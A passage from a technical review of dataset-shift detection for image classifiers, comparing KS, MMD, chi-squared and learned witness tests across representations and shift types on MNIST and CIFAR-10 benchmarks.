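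The Bonferroni correction raises the required gap only slowly as the number of dimensions K grows. For two samples of n images each, the large-sample formula is

gap ≈ √( ln(2K/α) / n )

For a gap of fixed size, the number of images needed grows only with the logarithm of K, the number of dimensions tested. Testing 32 dimensions takes about 1.9 times as many images as testing one, and testing 784 takes about 2.8 times as many. If reducing 784 dimensions to 32 halved the largest gap, the test would need more images overall despite the milder correction, because detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many images.

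MMD avoids the correction, but its kernel depends on the total distance between two images, so a large change in a few pixels may be lost among the ordinary differences in all the others. Per-dimension KS needs only one dimension with a large gap, whereas MMD should do better on a shift that moves every dimension a little. This trade-off is a plausible reason for the near tie, but the 2019 experiments did not test it. They also did not include a shift designed to change only the relation between dimensions, where MMD should have the advantage.

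The result also depends on a particular kernel. A conference reviewer of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues asked whether the choice of kernel could affect the results. It plausibly could, because the printed formula divides the squared distance between two points by the median distance, not by the square of the median. If the median distance is 10, two points that far apart have a similarity of e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. Dividing by the squared median would give e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If the software followed the printed formula, most pairs of images would have had a similarity near zero, and the few closest pairs would have dominated the statistic. The result would also depend on whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

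Kübler and colleagues reran the same shifts with MMDAgg, a kernel test that combines several kernel widths and adjusts the threshold for the number of widths. They used a Laplacian kernel with eleven widths, apparently on the images themselves. With 100 images, MMDAgg detected 43% of shifts, compared with 28% for the single kernel on raw pixels. With 1,000 images, the advantage was only three points (58% against 55%).

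*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) reports similar results, but only for some data. Its experiments compare different sets of MNIST digits after adding noise. A single Gaussian kernel with the median width did about as well as a combination of kernels on clean or slightly noisy digits. When the images also had reduced contrast, the combinations did better overall. A poor result with the median-width kernel therefore doesn't rule out kernel tests.

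### Why soft outputs lead with KS and trail with MMD

The lead of soft outputs with KS extends beyond label shift, the case covered by the theory behind label-classifier outputs. Knock-out is the only pure label shift among the ten types, and seven of the others alter pixels without changing class frequencies. Across those seven, soft outputs with KS detected an average of 66% of shifts at 1,000 images, compared with 57% for the untrained autoencoder with MMD.

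Having only ten numbers to test is not the main reason for the soft outputs' advantage either. By the formula above, going from 32 dimensions to ten reduces the number of images needed for a given gap by about 16%, but the soft outputs needed only a tenth as many images as the trained autoencoder to reach 47%. The gaps themselves must therefore have been larger, probably because a classifier becomes less certain when its inputs look unfamiliar, even if it still chooses the correct class.

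Among the MMD pairs, the same outputs came last at 1,000 images, with 50%. This can happen because the KS test uses only the order of the values, while MMD uses the distances between them. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 for every clean image and 0.99 for every slightly blurred one, and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. In each dimension, the 90% of images that belong to other classes move from about 0.0001 to about 0.001, so KS finds a gap of 0.9. But the blur moves each output by only about 0.01, while the outputs for two images of different classes are about 1.4 apart, so the blur hardly changes the kernel values.

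When a classifier is this confident, the kernel has practically two values, 1 for a pair of images with the same predicted class and some constant κ₀ for any other pair. The true MMD² then reduces to

MMD² ≈ (1 − κ₀) · Σ_c (p_c − q_c)²

where p_c and q_c are the shares of the two samples that the classifier assigns to class c. Apart from a constant, this measures only the change in predicted class frequencies, which is also what the chi-squared test on hard outputs measures. The two pairs did in fact end up close together at 1,000 images, at 50% and 46%. The explanation remains a conjecture. Running MMD on the logarithms of the probabilities would be a simple way to test it, since logarithms spread out the values near zero.

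With the chi-squared test, hard outputs detected 22% of shifts at 100 images and 46% at 1,000, about 25 percentage points less than soft outputs with KS at both sizes. Hard outputs record only the predicted class, which stays the same until another class becomes more probable, so most changes in confidence don't affect them. Soft outputs are therefore the better choice when a monitor has access to the probabilities.

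### Why an untrained encoder does well

The untrained autoencoder, a network with random weights, leads the MMD tests, ahead of PCA and an autoencoder trained on tens of thousands of images. This is odd, and Rabanser and colleagues do not explain it. The lead may also be smaller than it appears from their printed averages. With 50 images, the untrained autoencoder's printed average is 40%, but the ten rates printed for the separate shift types average 33%, which would put it level with PCA and behind the trained autoencoder's 37%. With 100 images, the printed average is 43%, but the separate rates average 39%, one point ahead of both. With 1,000 images, both averages are 61%, two points ahead of the trained autoencoder.

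The comparison is therefore good evidence that training the autoencoder brought no clear benefit, but much weaker evidence that training did harm. Harm is possible in principle because training, unlike random weights, biases the encoder toward the information it needs to rebuild normal images, and an injected shift may affect other information.

Randomness alone is not enough, because sparse random projection, which is also random, detected only 54% of shifts with MMD at 1,000 images. Unlike that projection, the untrained encoder is nonlinear and has convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. These filters respond to local contrasts, which noise and blurring change throughout the image. That could explain the difference, but the grid includes no random network without convolutions for comparison.

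Another possibility is that the encoder mainly compensates for the kernel. MMDAgg had nearly the same detection rates as the untrained encoder with the single kernel:

| Kernel test | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained autoencoder, single kernel | 20 | 40 | 43 | 45 | 53 | 61 |
| MMDAgg | 20 | 40 | 43 | 46 | 52 | 58 |

If MMDAgg ran on raw pixels, choosing a better kernel improved detection almost as much as using the random encoder. Repeating the experiment with a well-chosen kernel on every representation, and with several sets of random weights, would distinguish between these explanations.

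The encoder is easy to try because it needs no training or labels. DataEval's *Drift MMD*, the documentation of a software tool that draws on the 2019 study, lists both untrained autoencoders and classifier outputs as ways to reduce the data. With a kernel test like the one in that study, the autoencoder scores 61% in the grid at 1,000 images, compared with 50% for classifier outputs. Per-dimension KS is the better test for someone who prefers to monitor the classifier's outputs.

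### The running time of the kernel test

The MMD rows stop at 1,000 images because the test uses the similarity of every pair of points in the pooled data. Two samples of 1,000 give a 2,000 × 2,000 table, or 4 million entries. Two samples of 10,000 give 400 million, which take up 3.2 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Each permutation reuses these similarities but has to sum them again in a different arrangement. A KS test only sorts the values in each dimension, so its running time grows only slightly faster than the sample size.

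This was a practical limit in 2019. Kübler and colleagues later ran MMDAgg on 10,000 images, after its designers helped them with a memory problem. It detected 79% of shifts, the same share as KS on soft label-classifier outputs. So the missing entries in the 2019 grid are no reason to assume that kernel tests fall behind on large samples.

*A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) introduces a faster version of MMD that takes its threshold from a normal distribution and so needs no permutations. Its MNIST experiment drew 100 images from each of two overlapping sets of digits, such as {2, 4, 8, 9} and {3, 4, 7, 9}, and repeated this 100 times. As the sets came to share more digits, every method detected the difference less often, but the new test and an earlier one called cross-MMD lost power more slowly than the other fast versions. The experiment compared only fast versions, so it does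 not show how much power they lose relative to the full test. With a few hundred images there is little reason to accept that loss, since the full table is still small.

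## Choosing a pair for a given kind of shift

The averages in the 2019 grid mix shifts that a good pair almost always detects with shifts it almost never detects. Rabanser and colleagues reported rates by shift type only for the best pair under each test: soft label-classifier outputs with per-dimension KS, and the untrained autoencoder with MMD. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each pair detected the shift.

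| Injected shift | Outputs + KS: 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Autoencoder + MMD: 10 images | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Medium noise | 0 | 13 | 23 | 37 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Large noise | 17 | 63 | 87 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
| Small transformation | 0 | 30 | 70 | 93 | 17 | 30 | 63 |
| Medium transformation | 30 | 67 | 90 | 100 | 23 | 40 | 70 |
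| Large transformation | 30 | 70 | 97 | 100 | 30 | 47 | 87 |
| Adversarial | 13 | 43 | 83 | 90 | 3 | 27 | 40 |
| Knock-out | 0 | 7 | 40 | 70 | 10 | 13 | 30 |
| Medium transformation + knock-out | 13 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 53 | 87 |
| Only zeros + medium transformation | 67 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27 | 100 | 100 |

Each rate comes from 30 runs, so two rates near 50% must differ by about 25 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. By that standard, the class outputs clearly lead on the adversarial shift with 1,000 images, on medium transformations with 100, and on each combined shift at one of the smaller sample sizes. The autoencoder clearly leads only on large noise with ten images.

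### The 2026 rerun

Pullu and colleagues reran three other pairs: KS on raw pixels, KS on sparse random projections and MMD on raw pixels. The mean absolute difference between the new and published rates, taken over the sample sizes, was between 3.0 and 5.3 percentage points, depending on the pair. The rates were within 0.7 points of each other for MMD with 1,000 images and for raw-pixel KS with 10,000.

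Random projections were the exception. The rerun detected about 1% of shifts with ten images, compared with 15% in 2019, and about 41% with 1,000 images, compared with 55%. The coarse steps of the KS statistic can explain the first difference, but the second remains unexplained. Rabanser and colleagues may have used a larger reference sample, which would have made detection easier at both sample sizes. They may also have drawn only one random matrix per dataset, in which case a lucky draw would have affected every run on that dataset.

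Pullu and colleagues did not rerun the class outputs or the untrained autoencoder, so the good agreement is not evidence about the two best pairs. Their study does give a second set of results by shift type. The next table shows the smallest sample size from which the median p-value stayed below 0.05. A dash means that no tested size met this criterion. The MMD runs stop at 1,000 images.

| Injected shift | Raw pixels + KS: 100% affected | 50% | 10% | Raw pixels + MMD: 100% affected | 50% | 10% |
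|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 1,000 | – | – |
| Transformation | 200 | 500 | – | 200 | 500 | – |
| Knock-out | 10,000 | 10,000 | – | 500 | – | – |

These medians pool equal numbers of runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A test that always rejects on one dataset and never on the other has a median at the boundary, so the sizes are only a rough guide.

### Noise

Neither of the best pairs reliably detected small noise. Their highest detection rate was 10%, or three of 30 runs, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject in three or more of 30 runs about one time in five even without any shift. The 2019 text contradicts itself on medium noise, listing it both as easily detectable and as hard to detect even with many samples. The rates support the second description, since tests on the class outputs detected medium noise in only 37% of runs with 10,000 images.

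The class outputs are poor at detecting slight image noise because a good classifier gives nearly the same output for a slightly noisy image as for a clean one. They reveal the noise only if it is strong enough to change the classifier's confidence.

MMD has a different difficulty, because it relies on distances between images and only the large noise changes those much. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, two MNIST digits are typically about 10 apart, a squared distance of roughly 100. Independent noise with standard deviation σ adds about 784σ² to the squared distance between a clean image and a noisy one, which is about 0.01, 1.2 and 120 for the three noise strengths tested.

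Weak noise also largely cancels out of the MMD formula. Suppose it lowers the average similarity between a clean and a noisy image by b. Two noisy images both carry noise, so their average similarity falls by about 2b. Write A for the average similarity between clean images:

MMD² ≈ A + (A − 2b) − 2(A − b) = 0

The remaining term is second-order and grows with the fourth power of σ. When the noise is weak, reducing σ tenfold therefore makes the true MMD² about ten thousand times smaller.

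The untrained autoencoder may avoid part of this cancellation. Convolutional networks commonly set negative filter responses to zero, so noise on a flat background produces positive responses where there were none. The noise therefore changes the average code as well as the spread of the codes, and MMD detects a change in the average more easily than a change in the spread. This would fit the autoencoder's good results on large noise, though Rabanser and colleagues did not test the explanation.

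### Why KS on raw pixels finds noise sooner than MMD

In the rerun, with every image noisy, KS on raw pixels needed 50 images and MMD on the same pixels needed 1,000. The black border pixels of MNIST are a likely reason, since even faint noise makes about half of their values positive. If δ is the affected fraction, the expected KS gap is D = δ/2. With the Bonferroni correction for 784 pixels, the number of images needed in each sample is

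n ≈ ln(2 × 784 / 0.05) / D² ≈ 10.35 / D²

This gives about 41 images when all are affected, 166 when half are, and 4,100 when 10% are. The median p-values fell below 0.05 at the next larger sizes tested, which were 50, 200 and 10,000 images.

The match is partly luck. MNIST has many such pixels, and the largest gap among them will usually exceed δ/2, so fewer images should be enough on MNIST alone. But the pooled medians could not have fallen so low unless some CIFAR-10 runs also had fairly low p-values. Separate results for each dataset and noise strength would show whether the borders are the reason. If they are, KS should detect the faintest noise on MNIST with almost as few images as the strongest, and it should do much worse on CIFAR-10.

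These pixels do little to help MMD detect the shift, because MMD adds up differences over the whole image and a tiny change in a black corner hardly affects the total. *PTED* (Stone, 2026) makes the general point that when a discrepancy is confined to a few coordinates, the variation in all the others dilutes it.

Stone's experiments show that the KS test does not always detect noise well. They compared two samples of 2,048 images from MNIST, and later from CIFAR-10, after adding white noise to one of them. Stone ran KS on only the first principal component, rather than on every pixel, and it failed to detect even the strongest noise, while MMD on the raw pixels detected small amounts on MNIST. The first component of MNIST has a standard deviation of about 2.26, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.39, the large setting in the 2019 benchmark, would raise it only to about 2.30. The same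 noise would change the distribution of a border pixel much more, because border pixels hardly vary without noise.

Sparse random projection has a similar weakness. Each of its outputs combines about 28 MNIST pixels, so the ordinary variation of the digits masks changes in the border pixels. In the rerun, KS on these projections was the slowest of the three pairs to detect noise. Its median p-value at 1,000 images was still 0.071 when every image was noisy.

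For noise, the untrained autoencoder with MMD is the better of the two best pairs. KS on raw pixels takes little compute and is worth adding when some input features are normally constant, such as a black border or an unused sensor channel. Tests trained on the raw pixels also do much better on weak noise than tests on the class outputs.

### Image transformations

The ranking reverses for rotated, shifted and enlarged images. With 100 images, the class outputs detected the medium transformation in 67% of runs and the autoencoder in 40%. With 1,000 images, the class outputs had the higher detection rate at all three strengths, by 7 to 20 percentage points.

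A 40-degree rotation preserves most of an image's local contrast, which the filters of a random convolutional network measure, but it changes the shape that the classifier has learned to recognise. Some sevens will start to resemble other digits, and the classifier's probabilities will spread over several classes. On MNIST with the medium transformation, Rabanser and colleagues found that the class outputs needed the fewest images to detect the shift, whatever fraction of the images was affected. The classifier's accuracy also fell further as they transformed more images.

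The two effects often occur together, since a transformation that changes the outputs may well cause errors too. But one does not imply the other. In the COIL-100 experiment, the tests detected the change of viewing angle even though the classifier stayed just as accurate.

The class outputs need many images to detect the small transformation (a 10-degree rotation with slight movement and zoom). They never detected it with 10 or 20 images. Their detection rate was 30% with 100 images, the same as the autoencoder's, and rose to 70% with 1,000 and 93% with 10,000. A slight tilt changes the classifier's outputs only a little, though more than weak noise does.

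On raw pixels, KS and MMD did equally well in the rerun, both needing 200 images when every image was transformed and 500 when half were. The 1/δ² rule predicts 800 images when 50% are affected and 20,000 when 10% are. The second prediction is consistent with the 10% setting, where the median p-value of KS stayed above 0.05 even with 10,000 images.

### Missing classes

In a knock-out, let the share of the reduced class fall from π to π′, and let F_A and F_B be the cumulative curves of some output for that class and for all other classes together. Since the images within each group have not changed,

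F_p(z) − F_q(z) = (π − π′) · (F_A(z) − F_B(z))

The largest possible gap is therefore the change in the class's share, and a representation reaches it only if it separates the class completely from the rest. A near-perfect classifier's probability for "zero" does this, because it is close to 1 for zeros and close to 0 for everything else. This makes class outputs the natural choice for this kind of shift.

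With ten outputs, each KS test has to reach 0.05/10 = 0.005, and for equal samples of n images the large-sample formula gives

n ≈ 5.99 / D²

At this size, the expected gap equals the gap needed for rejection, so the test detects the shift in about half the runs. The table compares KS with a chi-squared test on the predicted classes, again assuming a near-perfect classifier and a detection rate of about 50%.

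| Share of zeros removed | Zeros left in the test sample | Gap D | KS, equal samples | KS, 10,000 reference images | Chi-squared, equal samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.100 | 600 | 310 | 85 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.047 | 2,700 | 1,500 | 550 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.009 | 72,000 | Out of reach | 18,000 |

With samples of equal size, KS on the class outputs should reliably detect only complete removal at 1,000 images. At 10,000 it should also detect the removal of half, but it should not detect the removal of 10% at either size. Pooled over the three settings, as in the 2019 results, the detection rates would be about 33% at 1,000 images and 67% at 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues observed 40% and 70%, or 12 and 21 runs out of 30. The differences in detectability between settings therefore explain most of the pattern, and the low rates don't indicate a poor classifier.

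The result for 500 images fits less well. The pair detected the shift in 33% of runs, the rate expected if it caught every complete removal, although with reference and test samples of equal size it should have missed many of them. A reference sample of 10,000 images would explain this, since about 310 test images are then enough, but thirty runs are too few to confirm this. With 10,000 reference images, KS is also unlikely to detect the removal of 10% of the zeros, even from an unlimited number of new images, because chance variation in the reference sample alone means the gap must reach 0.017 to be detected.

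In the last column, KS needs four to seven times as many images as chi-squared because it applies the same threshold everywhere along the cumulative curve. That threshold has to allow for the chance variation of a 50% share, which is larger than that of a 10% share. Chi-squared compares each class count with its own expected variation. In the 2019 grid, chi-squared on hard outputs was among the worst pairs on average, but most of the injected shifts were changes to the pixels. The printed rates by shift type omit this pair, so its advantage over KS is a prediction. It is still worth running alongside KS when the classifier is accurate and class frequencies are the main expected change, since the only extra computation is counting the predictions.

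In the rerun with 1,000 images, MMD on raw pixels detected the knock-out more often than one might expect, in 60% of runs on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, or about 43% on average. That is close to the 40% for class outputs in 2019, although the two figures come from different implementations. The two KS pairs reached at most 27% and 13%. Pullu and colleagues describe the knock-out as changing the class frequencies without directly changing p(x), but removing a class does change p(x).

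KS on raw pixels is poor at detecting missing zeros because no single pixel separates zeros from all other digits. If the best pixel gave a gap of 0.7 between the two groups, removing every zero would produce D = 0.07, and the test would need about 2,100 images. In the rerun, the median p-value was at least 0.39 with 1,000 images and fell below 0.05 only at 10,000. KS can do better on a direction that combines many pixels. When Stone gradually reduced the share of zeros in MNIST samples of 2,048 images, KS on the first principal component was nearly as sensitive as MMD.

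The first principal component works for missing zeros but fails completely for noise. Stone similarly found, across many methods and shifts, that a method usually either came close to the others or missed the shift altogether. A user who can't predict the kind of shift therefore gains more by covering the shifts a pair misses than by seeking a few extra points of detection rate.

### Adversarial images

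With 1,000 images, the class outputs have their largest advantage on adversarial images, with 83% against 40% for the autoencoder. The attack is designed to change the classifier's outputs, but it changes the image itself only slightly. If the fast gradient sign method changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common choice, the total change has a length of about 1.7, while two photographs are typically nearly 20 apart. Stone warns that such a small change can leave the distances between images almost the same even though it moves the image away from anything in the normal data.

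This also makes the 83% hard to interpret. The attack may have targeted the label classifier itself, and the rate could be lower for an attack on a different model. Rabanser and colleagues say they don't offer their detectors as a defence against worst-case attacks. Someone who knows which outputs a hospital or company monitors could try to change individual predictions while keeping the overall distribution of outputs the same.

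On raw pixels, the rerun found almost nothing on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 images, both KS pairs detected 0% of the adversarial shifts and MMD detected 7% (one run in 15), about the rate expected from false alarms. Pooled over both datasets, the median p-values went up and down as sample size increased instead of falling steadily, although MMD did reach a median p-value of about 0.02 with 500 to 1,000 images when every image was adversarial.

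*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) supports the poor result for MMD on CIFAR-10. In its experiments, a Gaussian-kernel MMD test failed to detect images altered by six attacks at a range of strengths. The paper gives three reasons: the Gaussian kernel has limited power to represent the differences, its width was not tuned for the task, and adversarial images are not independent of one another, although the standard test assumes they are. The first two reasons suggest that a better kernel could help.

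An earlier paper, *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), found the opposite on MNIST, where most attacks strongly increased both MMD and the energy distance, a related measure computed from the average distances between points. Small changes are probably easier to find in digits on a plain black background than in photographs, and the attacks also differed in strength and type. A good result on adversarial digits is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on photographs.

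### Combined shifts

With 50 to 1,000 images, the class outputs detected both combined shifts more often than any other type of shift. When only zeros remained, the class outputs detected the shift in 67% of runs with ten images and in every run with 20 or more, while the autoencoder needed 100 images to detect it in every run. With 50 images, the class outputs detected the medium transformation with a knock-out in 87% of runs, and the autoencoder detected it in 37%.

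In the 2019 design, the combined shift always transforms half of the images, whereas the plain transformation affects only 10% of them in a third of its runs. At least part of the improvement from 67% to 93% at 100 images comes from leaving out the harder 10% setting, so the result does not show that two changes together are much easier to detect than either alone. A fair comparison would transform the same share of images in both cases.

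Detection rates for combined shifts, the easiest category, also vary widely between datasets. In the rerun, they fell from 100% on MNIST digits to about 60% on CIFAR-10 photographs, so the high rates in the 2019 table are not good evidence that detection will work as well on more complicated inputs. A fast approximation of MMD performed much like the exact test, with detection rates of 98% on the combined MNIST shifts and 15% on the adversarial CIFAR-10 images.

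### Strength and affected fraction

Rabanser and colleagues also grouped their results into small, medium and large shifts. With 1,000 images, the class outputs detected 40% of small shifts, 66% of medium ones and 96% of large ones. These groups mix different kinds of shift: "small" includes the knock-out, weak noise and slight transformations, and "large" includes both combined shifts. The 40% for small shifts is an average of 10% for noise, 40% for the knock-out and 70% for transformations, so it is close to the actual rate only for the knock-out.

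With class outputs and 1,000 images, the detection rate rises from 10% to 23% to 87% as noise gets stronger, and from 70% to 90% to 97% as transformations get stronger. A user trying to detect noise this way therefore needs to know how strong it will be, while for transformations a larger sample can largely make up for a weaker shift.

The affected fraction matters at every sample size:

| Affected fraction | Outputs + KS: 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Autoencoder + MMD: 10 images | 100 | 1,000 |
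|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 25 | 54 | 66 | 12 | 26 | 44 |
| 50% | 14 | 53 | 72 | 85 | 19 | 41 | 60 |
| 100% | 26 | 64 | 84 | 86 | 29 | 53 | 78 |

The two combined shifts contribute much of the 54% detection rate for class outputs at an affected fraction of 10%. They make up 20 of the 100 runs, and the pair detected all 20, compared with 34 of the other 80 (about 43%). The effect is stronger with 100 images, where the combined shifts account for at least 18 of roughly 25 detections. The pair therefore detected the other eight types in perhaps one run in twelve, which is not far above the false-alarm rate, though small inconsistencies between the printed rates make this figure uncertain by a few runs.

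Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might suit the 10% setting better. An outlier detector scores each input separately, so the 90% of images that are normal do not dilute the evidence from the altered ones. This should work for strong noise or a digit turned by 90 degrees, but it cannot detect a missing class, because every remaining image is normal and only the class counts change.

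## Tests that learn what to look for

Principal components, autoencoder codes and class outputs are computed the same way whatever shift occurs, so a shift that barely changes their values is hard to detect. A learned test uses part of each sample to learn how the two differ, and the rest to check whether the difference is real. The domain classifier in the 2019 grid was a learned test, and it was one of the weakest pairs of representation and test on average. Kübler and colleagues showed in 2022 that a better-trained model and a finer-grained score remove much of that weakness.

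### The witness test

A witness is a function h that gives every input a score, and the test compares the average scores of the two samples. It has five steps:

1. Label every reference image 1 and every image in the test sample 0.
2. Set aside half of each sample.
3. On the remaining half, train a model h to predict the label with the smallest squared error.
4. On the half set aside, compute τ, the mean score of the reference images minus the mean score of the new ones.
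5. Shuffle the held-out scores between the two groups B times and count the number of times T that the shuffled τ is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is (T + 1)/(B + 1).

The shuffling takes little compute because the model scores each held-out image only once and needs no retraining. Adding one to both counts keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the significance level even in small samples. On two low-dimensional datasets without a shift, Kübler and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 4.8% and 4.3%, against a nominal 5%. The scores also help explain an alarm, since the images with the lowest scores are the most typical of the new data.

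### Why minimising squared error works

With N held-out images in total and a 5% significance level, the detection rate is approximately

Φ(√N · SNR − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the difference in mean scores relative to their spread. For samples of equal size,

SNR = τ / √(2(V_p + V_q))

where V_p and V_q are the variances of h in the two distributions. The best witness is the one with the highest SNR, but standard software rarely maximises this ratio, and estimates of it from the small batches used in training are biased. Kübler and colleagues proved that ordinary squared error leads to the same witness.

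The argument is short when the samples are equal in size. Let W be the average of V_p and V_q, and let r be the correlation between the score and the 0/1 label:

r² = (τ²/4) / (τ²/4 + W)

The label has a variance of ¼. If one stretches and shifts h to predict the label as well as possible, the remaining squared error is

¼(1 − r²) = ¼ / (1 + τ²/(4W)) = ¼ / (1 + SNR²)

Scaling h or adding a constant to it does not change its SNR, so the function that minimizes the error also maximizes the SNR. If the samples differ in size, the same result holds when the smaller sample gets more weight in training.

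When the two samples are the same size, the ideal witness is h*(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), the probability that image x came from the reference sample. A classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss estimates this probability, so its output works equally well as a witness.

If the best available witness has an SNR of 0.1, detecting the shift in 80% of runs takes about 620 held-out images, or samples of about 620 images each before the split. The squared error of this witness is only 1% lower than that of a model that outputs ½ for every image (0.2475 instead of 0.25). Overfitting can easily cancel such a small improvement, so the choice and tuning of the model matter a great deal. Kübler and colleagues left both to AutoGluon, an automated machine-learning (AutoML) program that tries many models and combines the best, and normally gave it five minutes.

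### What yes-or-no answers lose

The domain-classifier test is a witness test with the scores rounded to 0 or 1, and its accuracy is ½ + τ/2. Rounding gives an image with a score of 0.51 the same weight as one with a score of 0.99.

For example, if a shift moves one normally distributed measurement by a small fraction d of its standard deviation, comparing the measurement's averages gives an SNR of d/2, while comparing how often it exceeds the midpoint between them gives about 0.40d. The number of images needed is proportional to 1/SNR², so rounding increases that number by about 57%. Rounding doesn't increase it when the ideal witness has only two values, as when a single, perfectly recognisable class becomes rarer.

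Kübler and colleagues compared a test that uses a classifier's probabilities with one that uses its yes-or-no predictions, with the same kind of classifier for both. On Blob, with samples of 180 points, the test using probabilities detected the difference in 54% of runs and the test using yes-or-no predictions in 37%. On the 2019 shifts, the rates were 67% and 59% with 1,000 images, and 87% and 86% with 10,000.

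The gap was widest with ten images, where the test on probabilities detected 19% of shifts and the test on yes-or-no predictions detected 3%. The yes-or-no test reaches significance only if at least nine of its ten held-out predictions are right, while the test on probabilities can reach it with a less perfect separation.

### Learning a kernel or combining several

The deep-kernel test, MMD-D, learns a similarity measure instead of a score. It trains a neural network inside the kernel on half of each sample to maximise the estimated power of the MMD test, then runs the test on the other half. Kübler and colleagues show that the best kernel for large samples is h*(x) · h*(x′), the product of the ideal witness scores of the two images. So in theory a learned kernel has no advantage over a learned score, although one may be easier to train than the other.

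MMDAgg, the combined-kernel test from the earlier comparisons, does not require splitting the data, so it can use all the images for testing. However, it can adapt only within its fixed list of kernels.

### The 2022 rerun of the 2019 shifts

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each test detected the shift, averaged over all shift types, all affected fractions and both datasets. The rates for per-dimension KS and the fixed domain classifier are those published in 2019.

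| Test | 20 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML witness on raw pixels | 24 | 46 | 67 | 87 |
| AutoML witness on class outputs | 29 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| AutoML classifier, yes-or-no | 14 | 43 | 59 | 86 |
| Fixed domain classifier (2019) | 3 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Class outputs + KS (2019) | 28 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| MMDAgg | 28 | 43 | 58 | 79 |
| MMD-D | 19 | 36 | 56 | 65 |

With ten images, the AutoML witness on raw pixels detected 17% of shifts, slightly fewer than KS on the class outputs (19%) and MMDAgg (20%). It detected about the same share as KS at 100 images, three percentage points less at 1,000 and eight points more at 10,000.

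MMD-D did poorly for a test that trains a neural network, and even with 10,000 images it did worse than the fixed domain classifier. Kübler and colleagues used network designs and settings that its inventors chose for two particular tasks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and these may not suit the injected shifts. The MMDAgg result also depends on its settings, and its designers used a different list of kernels on the same shifts. With other settings, either method might do better than its row shows.

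The improvement over the 2019 domain classifier is large, at 86% against 67% with 10,000 images. Both versions in the table use yes-or-no predictions, so most of this difference must come from the model. Kübler and colleagues used AutoGluon's software for tables, which treats each pixel as a separate column, while the 2019 classifier was a ResNet-18, an image network. A large image network can be a poor choice when it has only a few hundred images to learn from. The AutoML test's documentation on PyPI, the index of Python software, likewise advises against AutoGluon's image models for small datasets and short training times.

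However, AutoML does not always produce a good model. A second program, Auto-Sklearn, detected only 49% of shifts with 10,000 images, far below AutoGluon and even below the fixed domain classifier. AutoGluon's detection rate rose from 81% with one minute of training to 88% with ten. On Higgs, a particle-physics dataset where the two distributions differ very slightly, longer training lowered the detection rate when data were scarce. With samples of 3,000 points, the rate fell from 33% after one minute to 25% after ten, and Kübler and colleagues suspect overfitting.

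### Unequal access to data

The tests in the table learned from different amounts of data. Rabanser and colleagues fitted PCA, the trained autoencoder and the label classifier on 40,000 or 50,000 extra images, and also gave the label classifier the correct class of each image. With samples of 100, the AutoML witness on raw pixels learned from only 50 reference images and 50 new ones, so it is impressive that it came within one point of the class outputs.

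The comparison is fair for a hospital that already runs a classifier, because the training is already done. For a team with no suitable classifier, the fair comparison is between the AutoML witness's 46% at 100 images and the 36% for KS on raw pixels.

The rerun used samples of equal size, so its results also understate what learned tests could do with a large archive of reference images. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) studied this case with a deep kernel on the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 and the 2,031 of CIFAR-10.1. The detection rate rose when the test used the surplus CIFAR-10 images instead of discarding them. With suitable weights, the AutoML witness could also use a large archive, though Kübler and colleagues did not try this.

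### A fixed representation or raw pixels

The averages conceal where the learned test gains. The next table separates the three strengths of noise from the other seven types of shift.

| Test | Noise: 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 | Other shifts: 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML witness on raw pixels | 50 | 75 | 88 | 44 | 64 | 87 |
| AutoML witness on class outputs | 20 | 30 | 35 | 58 | 80 | 88 |
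| Class outputs + KS (2019) | 26 | 40 | 49 | 59 | 83 | 93 |

At 10,000 images, the raw-pixel witness led only because of the noise shifts. On the other shifts, KS on the class outputs was still ahead by six points, and at 1,000 images it was ahead by 19.

The trade-off is clearest with small noise. With 10,000 images, the AutoML witness detected the noise in 80% of runs from the raw pixels and in 3% from the class outputs. The learning method was the same, so the difference comes from the representation, and no test on the class outputs can recover information those outputs leave out.

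MNIST's black borders make faint noise easier to find, but they can't be the whole explanation. With 10,000 images, the raw-pixel witness detected every shift that affected the entire test sample, including faint noise on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Class outputs work better than raw pixels when there are few images and the shift changes what the classifier recognises. With 1,000 images, the AutoML witness detected the medium transformation combined with a knock-out in every run using class outputs, but in only 67% of runs using raw pixels. Kübler and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A model can learn easily from ten class probabilities, but the test is then limited to differences that matter for classification. Using thousands of pixel values removes that limit, but the model needs many more images to find the relevant difference.

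Learning did not help once the inputs had been reduced to class outputs. KS on these outputs beat the AutoML witness by five points at 1,000 images and by seven at 10,000. KS uses all the images for the test, while the witness uses half of them for learning. With only ten numbers per image, there is apparently too little to learn to make up for the smaller test sample.

Learning what to look for also doesn't solve the problem of detecting shifts that affect only a small fraction of the images. With 10,000 images, 10% of them affected, the raw-pixel witness detected 68% of shifts and KS on the class outputs detected 66%. The rates rose to 94% and 85% when half the images were affected, and to 100% and 86% when all were.

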